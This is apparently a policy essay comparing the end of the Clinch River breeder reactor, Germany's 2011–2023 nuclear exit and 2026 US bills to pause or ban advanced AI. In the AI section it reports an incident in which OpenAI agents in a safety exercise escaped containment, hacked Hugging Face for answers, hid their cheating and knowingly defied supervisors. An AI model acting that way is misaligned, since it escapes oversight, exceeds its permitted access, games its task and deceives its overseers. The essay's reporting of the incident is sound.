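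Heritage and a taxpayers' group were soon working with environmentalists. Senators could vote to cut the reactor's funding because they feared either plutonium or deficits, so the groups did not need to agree about nuclear power. Sokolski went to work for Gordon Humphrey, a conservative Republican senator from New Hampshire who had won his seat narrowly and wanted the support of environmentalists there. An executive of Combustion Engineering, which made ordinary reactors, secretly helped Sokolski. The executive feared that breeders would need such large subsidies that nobody could tell what any reactor really cost.

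The votes moved steadily against the project:

| Date | Chamber | For the reactor | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | House | 246 | 162 |
| July 1977 | Senate | 49 | 38 |
| July 1981 | House | 206 | 186 |
| November 1981 | Senate | 48 | 46 |
| December 1982 | House | 196 | 217 |
| December 1982 | Senate | 49 | 48 |
| October 1983 | Senate | 40 | 56 |

LCV reported that when the House and Senate disagreed in December 1982, their negotiators allowed no money for construction, but some for engineering and for preparing the site, where bulldozers had started work that September. Congress also told the Department of Energy to look for private investors who could reduce the cost to the government.

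### The plan for private money

The department sent Congress a plan on 1 August 1983. Finishing the reactor would cost another $2.5 billion. The government would provide $1.5 billion, the utilities would pay the $175 million they still owed, and private investors would supply $825 million, of which $675 million would be loans and $150 million shares. In 1990, when the reactor was due to start, its owners would replace the loans and the interest on them with $1.04 billion in 30-year bonds. They would repay the bonds from electricity sales, at about $110 million a year.

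If the reactor cost too much, started late or earned too little, the government would make up the difference. It would also guarantee the shareholders' tax benefits on the full $825 million, although they had put in only $150 million. J. Dexter Peach of the GAO told a House subcommittee that the government would keep all the project's risks, except on the money the utilities had already pledged (Peach, 1983, *Private Financing for the Clinch River Breeder Reactor*). Private finance could have shown whether investors believed in the reactor, but with these guarantees they could invest even if they didn't.

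The Congressional Budget Office calculated that the private financing plan would cost the government $248 million more than paying for the reactor directly, in present value, which counts future money as worth less than money today. The plan would save the government $825 million during construction, but the government would give up the income from the electricity, and investors wanted a higher return than the government paid on its own borrowing. Shareholders would earn about 37 per cent a year after tax. The office tested six other sets of assumptions, and private financing was cheaper in only one, where the government sold its electricity to the TVA at cost for five years and the private owners did not.

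By the same calculations, even if the government paid directly, finished on time and sold the electricity for 30 years, it would still lose $1.1 billion in present value. To justify finishing the reactor, the knowledge gained from Clinch River would have to be worth at least that much, minus the cost of closing the project.

### The last vote

Baker put the plan before the Senate on 26 October 1983. Its $1.5 billion made up most of a supplementary spending bill. The Congressional Record (1983) quotes Humphrey telling other conservatives that "you do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative." He said research on breeders would continue without Clinch River. He also read out a Heritage memorandum comparing the plan to the bonds of a public power company in Washington State, which had just defaulted on $2.25 billion, and he mocked the argument that the country should finish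 the reactor because it had already spent $1.5 billion on it. The single appropriation would have ended annual votes on the project, and Humphrey objected that Congress would lose its chance to oversee it.

The Senate voted 56 to 40 for his motion to table the money, over the Reagan administration's opposition, according to LCV's *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor* (1983). Unlike in the later IFR votes, a vote to table was a vote against the reactor. The House had already left Clinch River out of its spending for the year, so the Senate vote ended the project. Sokolski writes that all "16 deciding votes" came from former supporters, but 16 was the margin of victory; since the previous December, the opponents had gained eight votes and the supporters had lost nine.

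### Whether the analysis mattered

Sokolski spent more than two years producing analysis against Clinch River, yet he concludes that analysis rarely starts or stops such projects. "Fears and hopes drive them," he writes. His best evidence is the conversation with Truluck, who seems to have changed sides because of Baker rather than uranium prices. He also describes a film of a government safety test in which concrete exploded on contact with hot sodium. The Department of Energy showed it to friendly congressional staff because it needed money for a steel liner, and one staffer later told Sokolski that several members had changed their votes as word spread. By mid-1983, cartoonists were ridiculing the reactor and a Washington comedy troupe was singing about it to the tune of "Old Man River".

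Cochran and colleagues accept that safety played a part, but give more weight to proliferation and to a growing conviction that breeders would not be needed or competitive for decades. The timing fits the economic explanation better than the proliferation one. Carter argued forcefully that the reactor was a proliferation risk, but failed to get it cancelled. Environmental groups kept making that argument under Reagan, who did not share their concern, but the senators who changed sides during his presidency were mostly hearing arguments about cost.

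Some of Sokolski's account also counts against his conclusion. He says that the Congressional Budget Office's report helped to push the project "over a political cliff". He also remembers making a graph that the reactor's supporters could not answer. He says it showed that from 1971 to 1983 Clinch River was always seven years and at least $2.1 billion from completion. The years are about right, since in 1972 the AEC expected the reactor to start in 1979, and in 1983 the department expected 1990. The dollar figure cannot be right for 1971, when the whole reactor was supposed to cost $400 million. But the cost of finishing did rise, from Carter's figure of $1.4 billion in 1977 to $2.5 billion in 1983. After inflation, six years of spending had brought the project hardly any closer to completion.

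The reactor probably would not have been cancelled without the economic case against it, but that case had been strong since 1977, and people had to be willing to act on it. Carter failed to cancel the reactor, but he may have made it easier for others to do so by delaying it. His four years of obstruction kept it unbuilt while the forecasts that justified it collapsed, and the Congressional Budget Office lists delays and funding restrictions among the reasons for its rising cost.

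In 1977 conservatives could see the reactor as a commitment to nuclear power and American leadership, but by 1983 many of them saw it as government waste and a favour to Howard Baker. They could vote against it to save money and make a popular gesture, without needing a view on how India or France would respond.

The IFR's opponents could claim smaller savings than Clinch River's opponents could. GAO's *Termination Cost of the Clinch Breeder Reactor Plant Project* (1981) reports the Department of Energy's 1981 estimate that closing Clinch River would cost $248 million to $422 million. It puts the cost of finishing the reactor at about $2.2 billion, or about $1.8 billion to $1.95 billion more than closing it. The higher of two estimates by the IFR's supporters put the extra cost of finishing its research at $100 million. Yet Congress paid for Clinch River for two more years and ended the IFR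 within a year of receiving the $100 million estimate. Clinch River had the support of the Senate majority leader, a president and a large group of contractors, while by 1994 the IFR had a president against it and little support from industry. The IFR's opponents could also reuse the attack that had worked in 1983, calling the research both a source of plutonium and a waste of public money, however little closing it would save.

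## Germany's closure of its nuclear plants, 2011 to 2023

Congress ended the IFR and Clinch River by refusing to fund them. Germany's power reactors belonged to electricity companies, which made money by running them. To close them, the government had to pass a law taking away the companies' right to produce power from them, and then defend the law in court. At the start of 2011 Germany had 17 reactors, which supplied about a quarter of its electricity. The last three closed on 15 April 2023.

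### From the first exit law to the last shutdown

Germans had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, when protesters gathered at the sites of planned plants. Fallout from Chernobyl reached much of the country in 1986 and strengthened the anti-nuclear movement. In 1998 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens, a party with roots in that movement. The coalition banned new reactors and negotiated a phase-out of nuclear power with the electricity companies. The phase-out became law in 2002.

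The 2002 law gave each plant an allowance of electricity that it could still produce, rather than a closing date. A company could transfer an old plant's allowance to a newer one. A plant had to close when its allowance ran out, and the last plants would have closed in about 2022. Angela Merkel's coalition, which took office after the 2009 election, wanted to use nuclear power as a "bridging technology". In December 2010 it raised the allowances enough to run the plants for another 12 years on average.

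Three months later, on 11 March 2011, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactor cores melted. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest German reactors off the grid. She appointed an ethics commission, which reported on 30 May. A law of 31 July cancelled the extra allowances and, for the first time, gave every plant a closing date. Eight reactors never restarted, and the other nine were to close in stages by the end of 2022. The law roughly restored the 2002 timetable, which Merkel's coalition had abandoned the previous autumn.

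The government held to the timetable for a decade. In 2021 it refused to let the plants run longer, "not even in view of climate considerations", according to its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Then Russia invaded Ukraine. Germany had been buying 55 per cent of its natural gas from Russia, according to Deschenes (2022), *Out of phase*, but at first the government still planned to close the last three reactors on schedule. In October 2022, after his coalition partners quarrelled over it, Chancellor Olaf Scholz decided that all three could run until mid-April, three and a half months past the deadline, because of fears that there would not be enough power that winter.

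### What moved the decision

Engineers learned little about German reactors from the Fukushima accident. *Germany's energy transition* (2011), by the Ethics Commission for Safe Energy Supply, states that "the risks of nuclear energy have not changed since Fukushima." But people saw those risks differently, because the accident had happened in a rich, technically advanced country, nobody could say for weeks how bad it would get, and the tsunami was larger than the plant's designers had planned for. Many Germans who had trusted expert assurances stopped doing so.

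They could also join an existing anti-nuclear movement. About 250,000 people protested in the weeks after the accident. On 27 March Merkel's party, the Christian Democrats, lost the state of Baden-Württemberg, which they had governed since 1953, and a Green went on to lead a state government for the first time. The oldest reactors were already off the grid by then, so the result cannot have caused the first closures, though fear of losing may have. The loss probably made it harder for Merkel to switch those reactors back on.

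The Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, approved the exit on 30 June by 513 votes to 79. Many of the opponents belonged to the Left Party, which wanted a faster exit. Carter had tried to stop Clinch River over the objections of a majority in Congress, whereas Merkel dropped her own policy and adopted one the opposition had held for years.

The electricity companies objected, but they had less to lose than one might expect. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) point out in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that the four big nuclear operators also owned many coal and gas plants, which earned more once the reactors closed. A tax on nuclear fuel would also have taken much of the profit from running the reactors longer.

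### The ethics commission's reasoning

The commission had 17 members, including a cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the sociologist Ulrich Beck and several former politicians. They disagreed on how to think about a very large accident.

Some members held what the report calls the categorical position. Engineers usually measure a risk by its expected value, the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would do. These members thought this method failed for nuclear power because nobody can calculate the probability of events outside the plant's design limits, or bound the damage in space or time. They concluded that a society shouldn't trade such a risk against anything else.

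Others held that every energy source carries risks, which people should compare as scientifically as they can. But both groups agreed that a rational person need not judge risks by expected value alone. Someone may reasonably regard a 1 per cent chance of €100 billion in damage as worse than a certain loss of €1 billion.

They also agreed that Germany should close its reactors as soon as it could replace them with something less risky, which they thought it could do within ten years. The members who compared risks relied on studies that found renewable energy and energy saving less dangerous than nuclear power. The commission took the lack of blackouts as proof that less risky sources could replace the reactors already off the grid.

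This was the weakest step in the report. Wind and solar farms run whenever the weather allows, so they could not produce more just because a reactor had stopped. The plants that could produce more burned coal and gas. The commission warned that the country could not simply replace nuclear power with fossil fuels, but it gave climate policy as the reason and did not compare how many people each would kill.

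### The Constitutional Court and the compensation

E.ON, RWE and the Swedish state company Vattenfall took the government to court, arguing that the 2011 law amounted to expropriation. Their claims totaled about €19 billion, according to a German newspaper report cited by Clean Energy Wire.

The plant operators lost on the main point. *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment of 6 December 2016, explains that expropriation requires the state, or someone it favours, to acquire the property, and nobody had done so here. The court also held that parliament could respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in Germany. It reasoned that when a technology depends so heavily on public acceptance, lawmakers may give weight to an event that changes only people's awareness of the risk.

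The companies won on two narrower points. The fixed closing dates would leave two of them unable to use up their 2002 allowances, which the state had granted as compensation for the first exit law. Some companies had also invested in their plants between December 2010 and March 2011 because the government had just told them the plants could run longer. The companies were not owed compensation for the extra 12 years themselves, because the government had given them as a political decision and the companies had barely had time to rely on them.

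Parliament amended the law in 2018 and expected to pay up to €1 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout*. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the amendment did not remedy the violations. The government and the companies settled in March 2021 for €2.428 billion. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million, and that Vattenfall dropped a case it had brought before an international tribunal. An environmental group called the sum much too high.

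The companies received €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer produce, according to RWE (2021). RWE also received about €20 million for wasted investments. Its other €860 million therefore covered about 26 million megawatt-hours, or two to three years' output from one large reactor.

The settlement is a poor measure of how much the exit harmed the country. It moved money from taxpayers to companies. It covered only losses that the constitution protected, so people who breathed more coal smoke could not claim compensation under it.

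### What the closures cost

Jarvis and colleagues tried to count those losses as well. They had to estimate how each German power plant would have operated if the closed reactors had kept running. Comparing the years before and after 2011 would be misleading, because coal became cheaper and wind and solar power grew quickly over the same period.

So they trained a machine-learning model on about 4.5 million hourly records from 2015 to 2017 to predict each plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs and the plant's features. They then used it to estimate every plant's output from 2010 to 2017 twice, once with the closures and once with the closed reactors running at about 80 per cent of capacity. They took the difference between the two estimates as the effect of the closures. The model was only moderately accurate for single hours but much more accurate for whole years,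 for which it explained 93 per cent of the variation in data not used to train it.

The exit removed an average of 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 terawatt-hours of this and gas replaced 8.3. Another 10.2 came from trade with neighbouring countries, largely because Germany exported less than it otherwise would have. The added pollution killed about 1,100 people a year, and the researchers valued each life at $7.9 million.

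| Yearly effect of the closures | Cost in billions of 2017 dollars |
|---|---|
| Running costlier plants and trading less power | 1.6 |
| Climate damage, at $50 per ton of carbon dioxide | 1.8 |
| Deaths from air pollution | 8.7 |
| Illness from air pollution | 0.2 |
| Lower accident risk and less waste | −0.2 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | 12.2 |

Most of the total comes from the estimate of deaths, which is uncertain. When the researchers used readings from pollution monitors near the plants instead of reported emissions, the cost of the deaths fell to $4.3 billion. They called the two results "remarkably consistent", although they differ by a factor of two. Valuing a life at $3 million would also cut the total to $6.4 billion. The $12 billion figure that some people still quote comes from an older draft. In the published version, which uses data up to 2019, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha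 (2022) put the cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

The researchers also assumed that without the 2011 decision the closed reactors would have run throughout the period, as the 2010 extension would have allowed. But under the 2002 law, some of the oldest would have used up their allowances within a few years anyway. Much of the cost is therefore due to the exit as a whole, and less to Merkel's change of mind.

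Jan Emblemsvåg produced a far larger estimate in 2024, calculating that Germany could have saved about €600 billion by keeping its reactors instead of speeding up renewables. In *Critical response to the scientific article*, Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at Fraunhofer argue that he counted the same money twice, because he added subsidies for wind and solar farms to the cost of building them, which the subsidies help cover. They also say that a proper study should compare complete energy systems, including investment. Jarvis and colleagues did not double-count, but their $12.2 billion figure leaves investment out. They estimate separately that keeping the reactors would have required about $10 billion in upgrades, while closing them required $8 billion to $28 billion in new fossil-fuel plants, so including investment would probably not change the overall result.

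### The case for the exit

Defenders of the exit usually begin by pointing out that Germany cut emissions while closing its reactors. Energy Transition's *Renewables replace nuclear and lower emissions simultaneously* (2019) correctly reports that the power sector's emissions fell by more than 15 per cent between 2010 and 2017, while renewable power grew nearly twice as fast as nuclear power shrank. But emissions could have fallen further if the reactors had kept running, because the same wind and solar farms could have replaced coal instead.

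The argument is stronger if the exit caused people to build those farms. After Fukushima, the government raised its 2020 target for renewable power from 30 to 35 per cent of electricity. When Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the exit caused the whole increase, their estimate of its yearly cost fell from $12.2 billion to $10.4 billion. A defender could reply that the exit did more than raise one target, since it also ended a decades-long national dispute and gave investors a clearer idea of what to expect. Those effects may be real, but they are hard to measure.

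The defenders' second argument is that the exit removed the risk of a nuclear accident. Jarvis and colleagues compared the exit's cost, $12 billion a year over 21 years or about $250 billion, with the highest estimate of the cost of Fukushima, $750 billion. For the exit to break even, the chance of such an accident in Germany during those years would have to be about one in three. They cite research suggesting that the world's reactors have a 50 per cent chance of an accident on that scale every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of those reactors, so the chance of one there over 21 years was about 1 per cent at most.

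The lower published figures make the exit easier to defend, but not by enough. At €3 billion a year, it would cost €63 billion over the same period. If the chance of an accident were 1 per cent, the accident would have to do €6.3 trillion of damage to justify that cost, roughly ten times the highest estimate for Fukushima. A German accident could well be worse, since much of Fukushima's fallout blew out to sea, but ten times worse is a lot to assume. Members of the commission who held the categorical position would reject the whole calculation because they did not believe anyone could know the probability of an accident.

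Waste is harder to price. The commission spoke of "eternal burdens" that one generation leaves to many others. Economists usually discount future harm, and over such long periods the result depends almost entirely on the discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, €1 billion of damage in 300 years counts as about €140,000 today. Someone who thinks people in the 24th century matter as much as we do will find that absurd. But closing the reactors early only prevented additional waste, and Germany still has to store what they had already produced. Under a law drafted in 2016, the companies were to contribute €23.5 billion towards storage, according to Seed Daily.

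### Whether the cost was overridden

The commission members who compared risks judged the drawbacks of closing the reactors to be smaller than the danger of running them, but they expected wind and solar power, not coal, to replace the reactors. No estimate of the drawbacks would have changed the minds of members who held the categorical position, although even they were willing to wait for safer replacements.

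In 2011 the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats, published a study that set out to model electricity prices and carbon dioxide emissions if Germany gave up nuclear power in 2015, 2020, 2022 or 2038. Neither measure includes deaths from air pollution, which Jarvis and colleagues later found to account for most of the cost of the phase-out.

Better numbers might not have changed many minds. In a 2015 survey, 81 per cent of Germans supported the exit. Deschenes suggests that people may not know what it costs, and that they can easily picture a nuclear accident but can rarely trace a death from pollution to one power station. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but plane and train accidents, which kill far fewer, cause more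 emotion. If that is right, most Germans did not consider the deaths from coal when they judged the exit. The government's one concession fits this explanation, because it came in response to a power shortage that every voter would have noticed.

The commission had expected a successful exit to influence other countries, and at least some Spaniards took Germany's as a model. In 2024 a reporter asked a representative of Spain's clean energy companies what would make the country drop its plan to close its reactors. She pointed to Germany and said, "We are following them," according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). In late November 2026 Spanish voters gave a decisive victory to conservative parties that favour nuclear power, though the election was mostly about other issues.

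Germany has not restarted any reactors, but people are again debating whether it should. The far-right party Alternative for Germany proposed a restart in March 2026, and veterans of the anti-nuclear movement opposed it, according to *歐洲能源變局／另類選擇黨欲重啟核電 德國反核世代：不能再走回頭路* (2026), a report by Taiwan's national news agency, CNA. In June, a group of former plant managers and other specialists wrote to the government that a restart was "technically feasible and sensible", according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). *Rückkehr zur Atomkraft*, a commentary on the German site News.de, responds to a study promising a quick return by arguing that reviving the plants within four years would cost more than it was worth.

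RWE had already called the exit irreversible in 2021. Restarting a partly dismantled reactor costs much more than keeping a working one open, so someone can think the closures were a mistake and still oppose a restart.

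## US bills to pause or ban advanced AI

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Like Germany's nuclear exit law, it would order private companies to stop work they want to continue. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the bill faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress.

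### What the bill would ban

The bill combines a halt with a pause. The halt would permanently ban anyone in the United States from building or deploying superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports two definitions of superintelligence: any system that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work, and any system that could devise and act on a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

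The sponsors had changed the first definition since announcing the bill on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary Sanders and Casar released that day, included systems that only "match" people across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The second definition is harder to apply because it depends on what a system could do rather than what it has done. A regulator can test a model's knowledge of chemistry, but has no safe way to test whether the model could overthrow a government.

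The pause applies to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. This threshold is low by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about twice as many operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, does very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in

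10^25 ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds

or about 29 days. At $2 an hour for each chip, that would cost about $14 million. Many companies well behind the frontier can afford this, and the pause would cover them too.

The end of the pause also depends on things the companies cannot control. A president could leave the department's top posts empty, or Congress could refuse to fund its staff. Congress ended the IFR through a spending bill, and a spending bill could also turn this pause into a halt without anyone voting for a halt.

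After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of scientific and technical advisers would help the department write its rules. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

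The bill would also ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including systems that a company uses only internally. It defines these as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, to get round restrictions and hack into computers, to help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

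### Whether existing models would be illegal

The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that this would outlaw models people already use. The article relies mainly on the sponsors' own words. In September they wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are on the list. The magazine also complained that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

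The sponsors could reply that "automate" means taking over the whole process of research, which is more than writing code for a human researcher. But the bill also covers systems that "greatly accelerate" research, and there is some evidence that current models do. On 5 November the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI would have been less than 1.5 times the old rate, which means AI was speeding up the work by at least a third, though a court might not count that as "greatly" accelerating it.

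A model could fail the deception test even more easily, because almost any chatbot that can write a persuasive letter can deceive someone if a user tells it to. Unless the department interpreted deception narrowly, this trait alone would cover most of the models people now use at work.

When Casar introduced the bill, he told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. That partly answers the complaint about the pause, but the ban on precursor traits is separate and, according to Reason, has no minimum model size. Sanders and Casar may accept more of the criticism than their opponents expect, since they argue that existing systems are dangerous. If so, they would be asking for something closer to a recall than a pause, which would affect everyone who uses the models.

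### Casar's narrower bill and a milder alternative

In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" against it that would last until people had better control of the situation. He called the bill a priority for the next Congress and thought some Republicans might support it.

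A narrower bill would leave most uses of AI alone and address what worries many supporters of a ban most, that a system that improves itself could become dangerous faster than anyone can respond. But it would be difficult to write and enforce. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to his larger bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. An engineer who asks a model to correct a line of training code is using AI to improve AI, and so is a company that lets a thousand agents run its experiments overnight. Congress would have to decide where between these cases the ban starts, and inspectors would have to find out what a company was doing internally even if it had released nothing.

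A year before the ban bill, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a milder proposal. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would have the Department of Energy, which sponsored the IFR, set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. This penalty would be serious for a start-up but small for the largest technology companies, some of which earn hundreds of millions of dollars in profit a day.

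### From an open letter to a bill

The idea of a legal pause reached a wide public in March 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

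No leading laboratory paused. Musk founded his own AI company, xAI, that year. Governments became more interested in the subject but chose to monitor the companies rather than stop them. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, and Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In October 2025 the institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Bengio signed again, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement replaced a deadline with conditions that might never be met, but it no longer asked for a pause on everything larger than the latest model.

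Five months later Sanders introduced a U.S. Senate bill, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which cited both the letter and the statement. His September bill revives the letter's pause on large training runs without the six-month limit. It also makes the ban on superintelligence permanent, whereas the 2025 statement would have allowed scientists and the public to lift it.

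Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has often criticised AI companies, thought this went too far. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) supported a federal agency and was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting several years, but opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban". A later Congress could repeal the ban, so it would be less permanent than the word suggests, but supporters of repeal would need enough votes, and Congress often finds it easier to leave an old law in place than to pass a new one.

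### The argument from danger

Sanders argues that the companies admit they don't fully understand what they are building. When he introduced the bill, he said, "You hit the brakes," and he told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a pandemic. Chernobyl helped both supporters and opponents of the IFR, and an AI disaster could likewise help either side.

He could also point to a recent incident. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were looking for answers to help them complete an assignment. They tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their human supervisors' instructions.

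This is good evidence that a leading company could not reliably contain its own models, and it makes simple promises of careful testing less convincing. It is weaker evidence that superintelligence would destroy humanity, since agents that cheat on an exercise may have no larger aim. People who expect cheating to become more ambitious as models improve will want to stop early, while those who see a fault in training will want engineers to fix it.

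Several employees of AI companies signed statements supporting the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems team, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind and was speaking personally, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". In 1994, politicians could discount Argonne staff's testimony for the IFR as self-interest. Self-interest does not explain the AI employees' statements, because they were arguing against their employers' main business. However, a handful of signatories may not represent the views of most of their colleagues.

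Some critics accept that the danger is real but dispute the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach". A column in the conservative outlet Townhall, *It Wouldn’t Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026), recommended regulation and better security instead.

### What a pause would cost

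Opponents also argue that a pause would reduce economic growth. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, written before the September bill, compares AI to mechanisation and computers, which removed some jobs and made people more productive in others. It warns that a country that stops investing in AI infrastructure now "will be choosing decline tomorrow".

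On 17 November 2026 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that companies use to train AI, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). About 93 per cent of it came from data centres, and the company's net income was $65.3 billion. The whole ALMR programme cost about $100 million a year. Nvidia now takes in about $53 million an hour, so its revenue matches that annual cost in about two hours, or about four after adjusting for inflation.

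Nvidia's revenue shows how much investors stand to lose from a pause. It doesn't measure the cost to the country, because companies would still need chips to run their existing models and would spend the money saved on training elsewhere. The IFR had few private backers to defend it, but an AI pause would threaten some of the richest companies in the world, which can pay for lobbyists and lawyers and whose shares are in many Americans' pensions.

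Even so, cost alone is a weak argument against a pause for someone who thinks the danger is substantial. Suppose a pause would cost the United States $1 trillion. If we value a life at $7.9 million, as Jarvis and colleagues did for Germany, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,700 trillion. The pause would then be worth the money if it lowered the chance of everyone in the country dying by more than about one in 2,700. Scholz, who considers catastrophe the most likely outcome, would find this an easy decision. A sceptic could accept the arithmetic and still reject the pause, because the calculation assumes that pausing makes people safer. Many opponents think it would make them less safe by letting China take the lead.

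### China and the White House

The Washington Examiner's columnist argued that nobody serious thinks China is considering a pause. Trump made a similar case at the United Nations on 22 September, the day before the bill was introduced. He rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said, "whoever wins superintelligence wins." Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory US pause without an international agreement.

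The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead the United States is and how long it stops. Trump told the same audience that the country was leading China "by a lot". If he is right, the United States could pause for a while and still be ahead, which weakens the case against a short pause. His claim does little to defend Sanders's bill, though, because any lead would eventually run out under a pause with no fixed end, and certainly under a permanent ban.

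The bill would have the new department work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Its sponsors do not expect other countries simply to follow the American example, as Carter had hoped they would with plutonium. Sanders also urged Trump to discuss limits with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who was on a state visit to Washington that week. Steinhauser wanted a deal that was "enforceable, verifiable", and Representative Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement with China on basic inspections and safety standards.

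The disagreement is therefore partly about whether to stop or negotiate first. The bill would stop American companies before negotiations, which might show good faith but would also give up something the United States could have traded. Its critics would negotiate first, but companies would then keep training during the talks, and nobody would stop if the talks failed.

Industry leaders have set a similar condition. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in early 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did. Both can be sincere while nobody slows down. A US law could solve this problem among American companies by stopping them all on the same day, but it could not solve it between countries.

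Trump would have to sign such a law, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. His tone changed several times that autumn. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

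Trump had moved some way from calling the risk a hoax. But most of these statements refer to the race with China, and even his mildest position would conflict with a compulsory pause. He might accept testing requirements or an agreement with Xi that he had negotiated himself. The president's budget office helped the IFR's opponents in 1994, but supporters of an AI pause have to persuade a president who wants to win the AI race.

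### Public opinion and the bill as a message

The polls are more encouraging for them. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey published on 8 October, found that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

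These answers show that people are uneasy, but they don't measure how many would accept the bill. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want only labels on fake videos, and "somewhat concerned" includes people who rarely think about the subject. Support would probably fall if a ban took away a tool people used every day. In 2011 Merkel faced an established anti-nuclear movement and an imminent state election. American politicians don't yet know whether unease about AI decides many votes.

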